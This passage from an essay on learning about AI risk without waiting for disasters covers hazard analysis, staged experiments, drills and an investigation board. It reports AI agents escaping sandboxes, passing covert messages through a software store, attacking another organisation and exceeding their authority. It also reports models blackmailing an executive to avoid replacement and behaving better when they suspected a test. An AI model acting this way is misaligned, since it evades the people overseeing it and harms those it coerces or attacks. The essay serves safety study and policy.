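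They tested the idea in a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. Without the rules, the analysis quickly found ways for private data to leak. With the rules, it found no leaks in any sequence of steps up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

Such a guarantee covers only the tools and routes that the analysts included in their model. OpenAI's agents used a software store as a message board, a route that an analyst might well have left out. Doshi and colleagues recommend agents with one narrow task because nobody can say precisely what a general-purpose agent should never do. But AI companies are selling general-purpose agents and using them for their own research.

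### How much the analysis can foresee

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) came close to describing the problem OpenAI had the following month. The paper applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. It bases the company on real developers' public documents and includes ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring and human review.

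One unsafe control action they highlighted was a safety team ordering an agent to stop after it had already done damage. They said this could happen because the company's procedure for deciding takes too long or because the warning reaches the team late. Both problems occurred at OpenAI in July. They also found that published safety frameworks named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it.

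This is good evidence that people can find organisational weaknesses without an accident. It is weaker evidence that a company would have fixed them in time, because the analysis produced many possible weaknesses and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank them. Ranking them would require a developer's records of past incidents, alerts and reviews. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts would probably produce different lists.

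One of the related methods is used to find accidents that can happen when everyone does their job normally. Applying it showed how staff might grant one exception after another, drop alerts that never seem to be useful, and review each change less carefully as the agent writes more code. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once. The method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, but the July agents were. STPA doesn't assume this, but an analyst using it still has to think of what a cleverer opponent might try.

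### Dobbe's case for system safety

Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and teaches at Delft University of Technology, argues that AI developers are neglecting decades of experience with automated systems. Training makes a model's bad outputs less likely, but it doesn't determine which outcomes must never happen or who will prevent them. In Leveson's experience, most serious software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, and very few from coding errors. Requirements are even harder to get right for language models, because people use them for so many purposes that nobody can write a complete set.

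Dobbe lists four requirements for safe control: a goal that includes safety limits, the power to affect the process, information about it, and an adequate model of how it works. He finds all four lacking in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of software that rated people's risk. The software used illegitimate data, and the system's designers had not considered what a false accusation would do to a family. Some of the accused families lost their homes. An analysis that included these families could have revealed the hazard before the first accusation.

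Dobbe also warns that organisations drift towards danger under pressure to save money, so an analysis made during design goes out of date. Companies therefore need audits, accident investigations and reporting systems while the technology is in use. System safety thus lets them rely less on accidents to learn, but they still need feedback. Dobbe thinks the greatest value of system safety may be in showing when people should not use AI at all, though companies selling AI have little reason to reach that conclusion.

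### Staged failures

Researchers can deliberately produce a failure in a laboratory and show it to people whom a diagram would not persuade. In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. The experiment harmed no one, and it showed that a model could attempt blackmail without being asked to.

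Critics replied that the researchers had built a story in which blackmail was the obvious next move. That is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary work, but the results still show that safety training had failed to rule blackmail out. An artificial set-up can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model suspects a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

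Another staged failure came before the July attack. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, point out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also broken out of a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then attack another organisation. They reasonably treat the July attack as the more serious event. An instructed escape reveals little about what a model would choose to do, but it is strong evidence that a model can get out, which an engineer building the next sandbox needs to know. People who dismissed the demonstration as contrived would have missed this lesson about containment.

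Researchers could make such demonstrations harder to dismiss by agreeing with sceptics beforehand on what result would change the sceptics' minds. They could also report how many set-ups produced no bad behaviour, because sceptics may otherwise suspect them of searching until they found one that did. Researchers who exaggerate weak results will find it harder to get attention for strong ones.

### Emergency exercises

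Emergency exercises test the people who would have to respond. After Three Mile Island, American regulators began requiring nuclear plants to rehearse emergencies with local authorities. Much of the planning needed to rehearse an AI emergency does not yet exist. Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, including what emergency plan would suit AI projects and governments. They want the plan to cover how people will learn the right lessons as well as limit the harm.

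A company could learn a lot from a surprise drill that the staff on duty believe is a real emergency. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests. A drill could have measured that delay months earlier and shown whether the people on call knew they had the authority to stop a run. Governments could run similar drills, for instance to find out how long an official would need to reach someone able to shut down a particular model.

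Like hazard analysis, drills only cover emergencies that somebody has thought of in advance. It is also easier to stop an imaginary test than a real one that has already cost millions of dollars.

### A permanent investigation board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the NTSB. The July attack made a government investigation more urgent. In September, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called on the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation.

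A board with the NTSB's powers could demand documents and testimony, inspect equipment and publish its findings without the company's approval. Like the NTSB, it would issue recommendations and leave penalties to others. It could bring in the company's engineers, who know the system best, while keeping control of the investigation. American law also bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to resist those conclusions.

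The 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry shows what such a body can add. Tesla's first statement said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay alert. The NTSB found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system had never been able to recognise a crossing lorry. Its investigation therefore identified a design that Tesla could change, in addition to the need for drivers to be careful.

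METR and Redwood Research could not ask why OpenAI's staff had let the June run continue, because OpenAI had set the terms of their inquiry. Covino and colleagues list questions that Congress could put to the company, including whether it had rules for telling its leaders about such incidents and whether staff followed them. They also want every leading developer to say how often its internal agents have exceeded their authority in the past year. They note that state laws would require little more than a summary, even for an incident serious enough to report. A board could demand the answers and compare them across companies. If it found a weakness at one company, the others could then guard against it.

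The board would need experts whom AI companies pay far more than a government does, and it would need access to computers powerful enough to rerun the models involved. It would also need good records, so Congress might have to require developers to log what their agents do. If serious accidents were rare, the board could practise on near misses, as long as the law let it investigate before anyone was hurt.

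### Leaving room for trial and error

All these methods rely to some degree on experts predicting what will go wrong. Wei and Heim note that checks before release can miss incidents because models may show unexpected abilities once people use them. Wildavsky objected to anticipation for a similar reason, though he made an exception for irreversible disasters.

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, applies a related argument to AI. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism", a world of experiment and competition, and "stasis", one of stability and control. Toner finds elements of stasis in several proposals from people worried about AI, such as licensing the training of advanced models, or having only a few AI projects so they are easier to supervise. Such plans depend on the people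 in charge choosing well, because if they choose badly, fewer people will be free to try something else.

Toner accepts that an AI catastrophe could kill or disempower everyone and permanently end experimentation, so people have to prevent it. But she thinks preventing it by concentrating power would also be a failure. She favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and technologies that help people defend themselves. She also supports openly released models, with some caution before releasing the most advanced ones.

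The events of 2026 support part of Toner's case. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and independent researchers traced the agents' edits to the chemistry wiki. A single supervisor watching only for the dangers on its list might have missed both. But letting anyone run experiments still risks one that harms everyone, and Toner admits she has no full answer to this.

### Which substitutes still need real failures

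Near-miss reporting and an investigation board both depend on having real failures to study, though small ones are enough. If AI systems become good at hiding what they do, there will be too few known failures to study just when the danger is greatest. Trial and error also depends on failures, and it works only if they stay small.

Hazard analysis, staged failures and exercises can begin without any incident, so they are the best protection if serious incidents come too late. Real failures would still help people decide which hazards to fix first and check whether laboratory results hold in the real world. Even a few near misses could help a lot with both, but people cannot check laboratory results about a decisive failure this way.

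A disaster can create pressure to act that these methods don't, but even that pressure may not be enough. According to AOPA, the FAA's deputy administrator had to fight a "significant bureaucratic battle" to get pilots the immunity that made them willing to report, even after 92 people had died on Flight 514.
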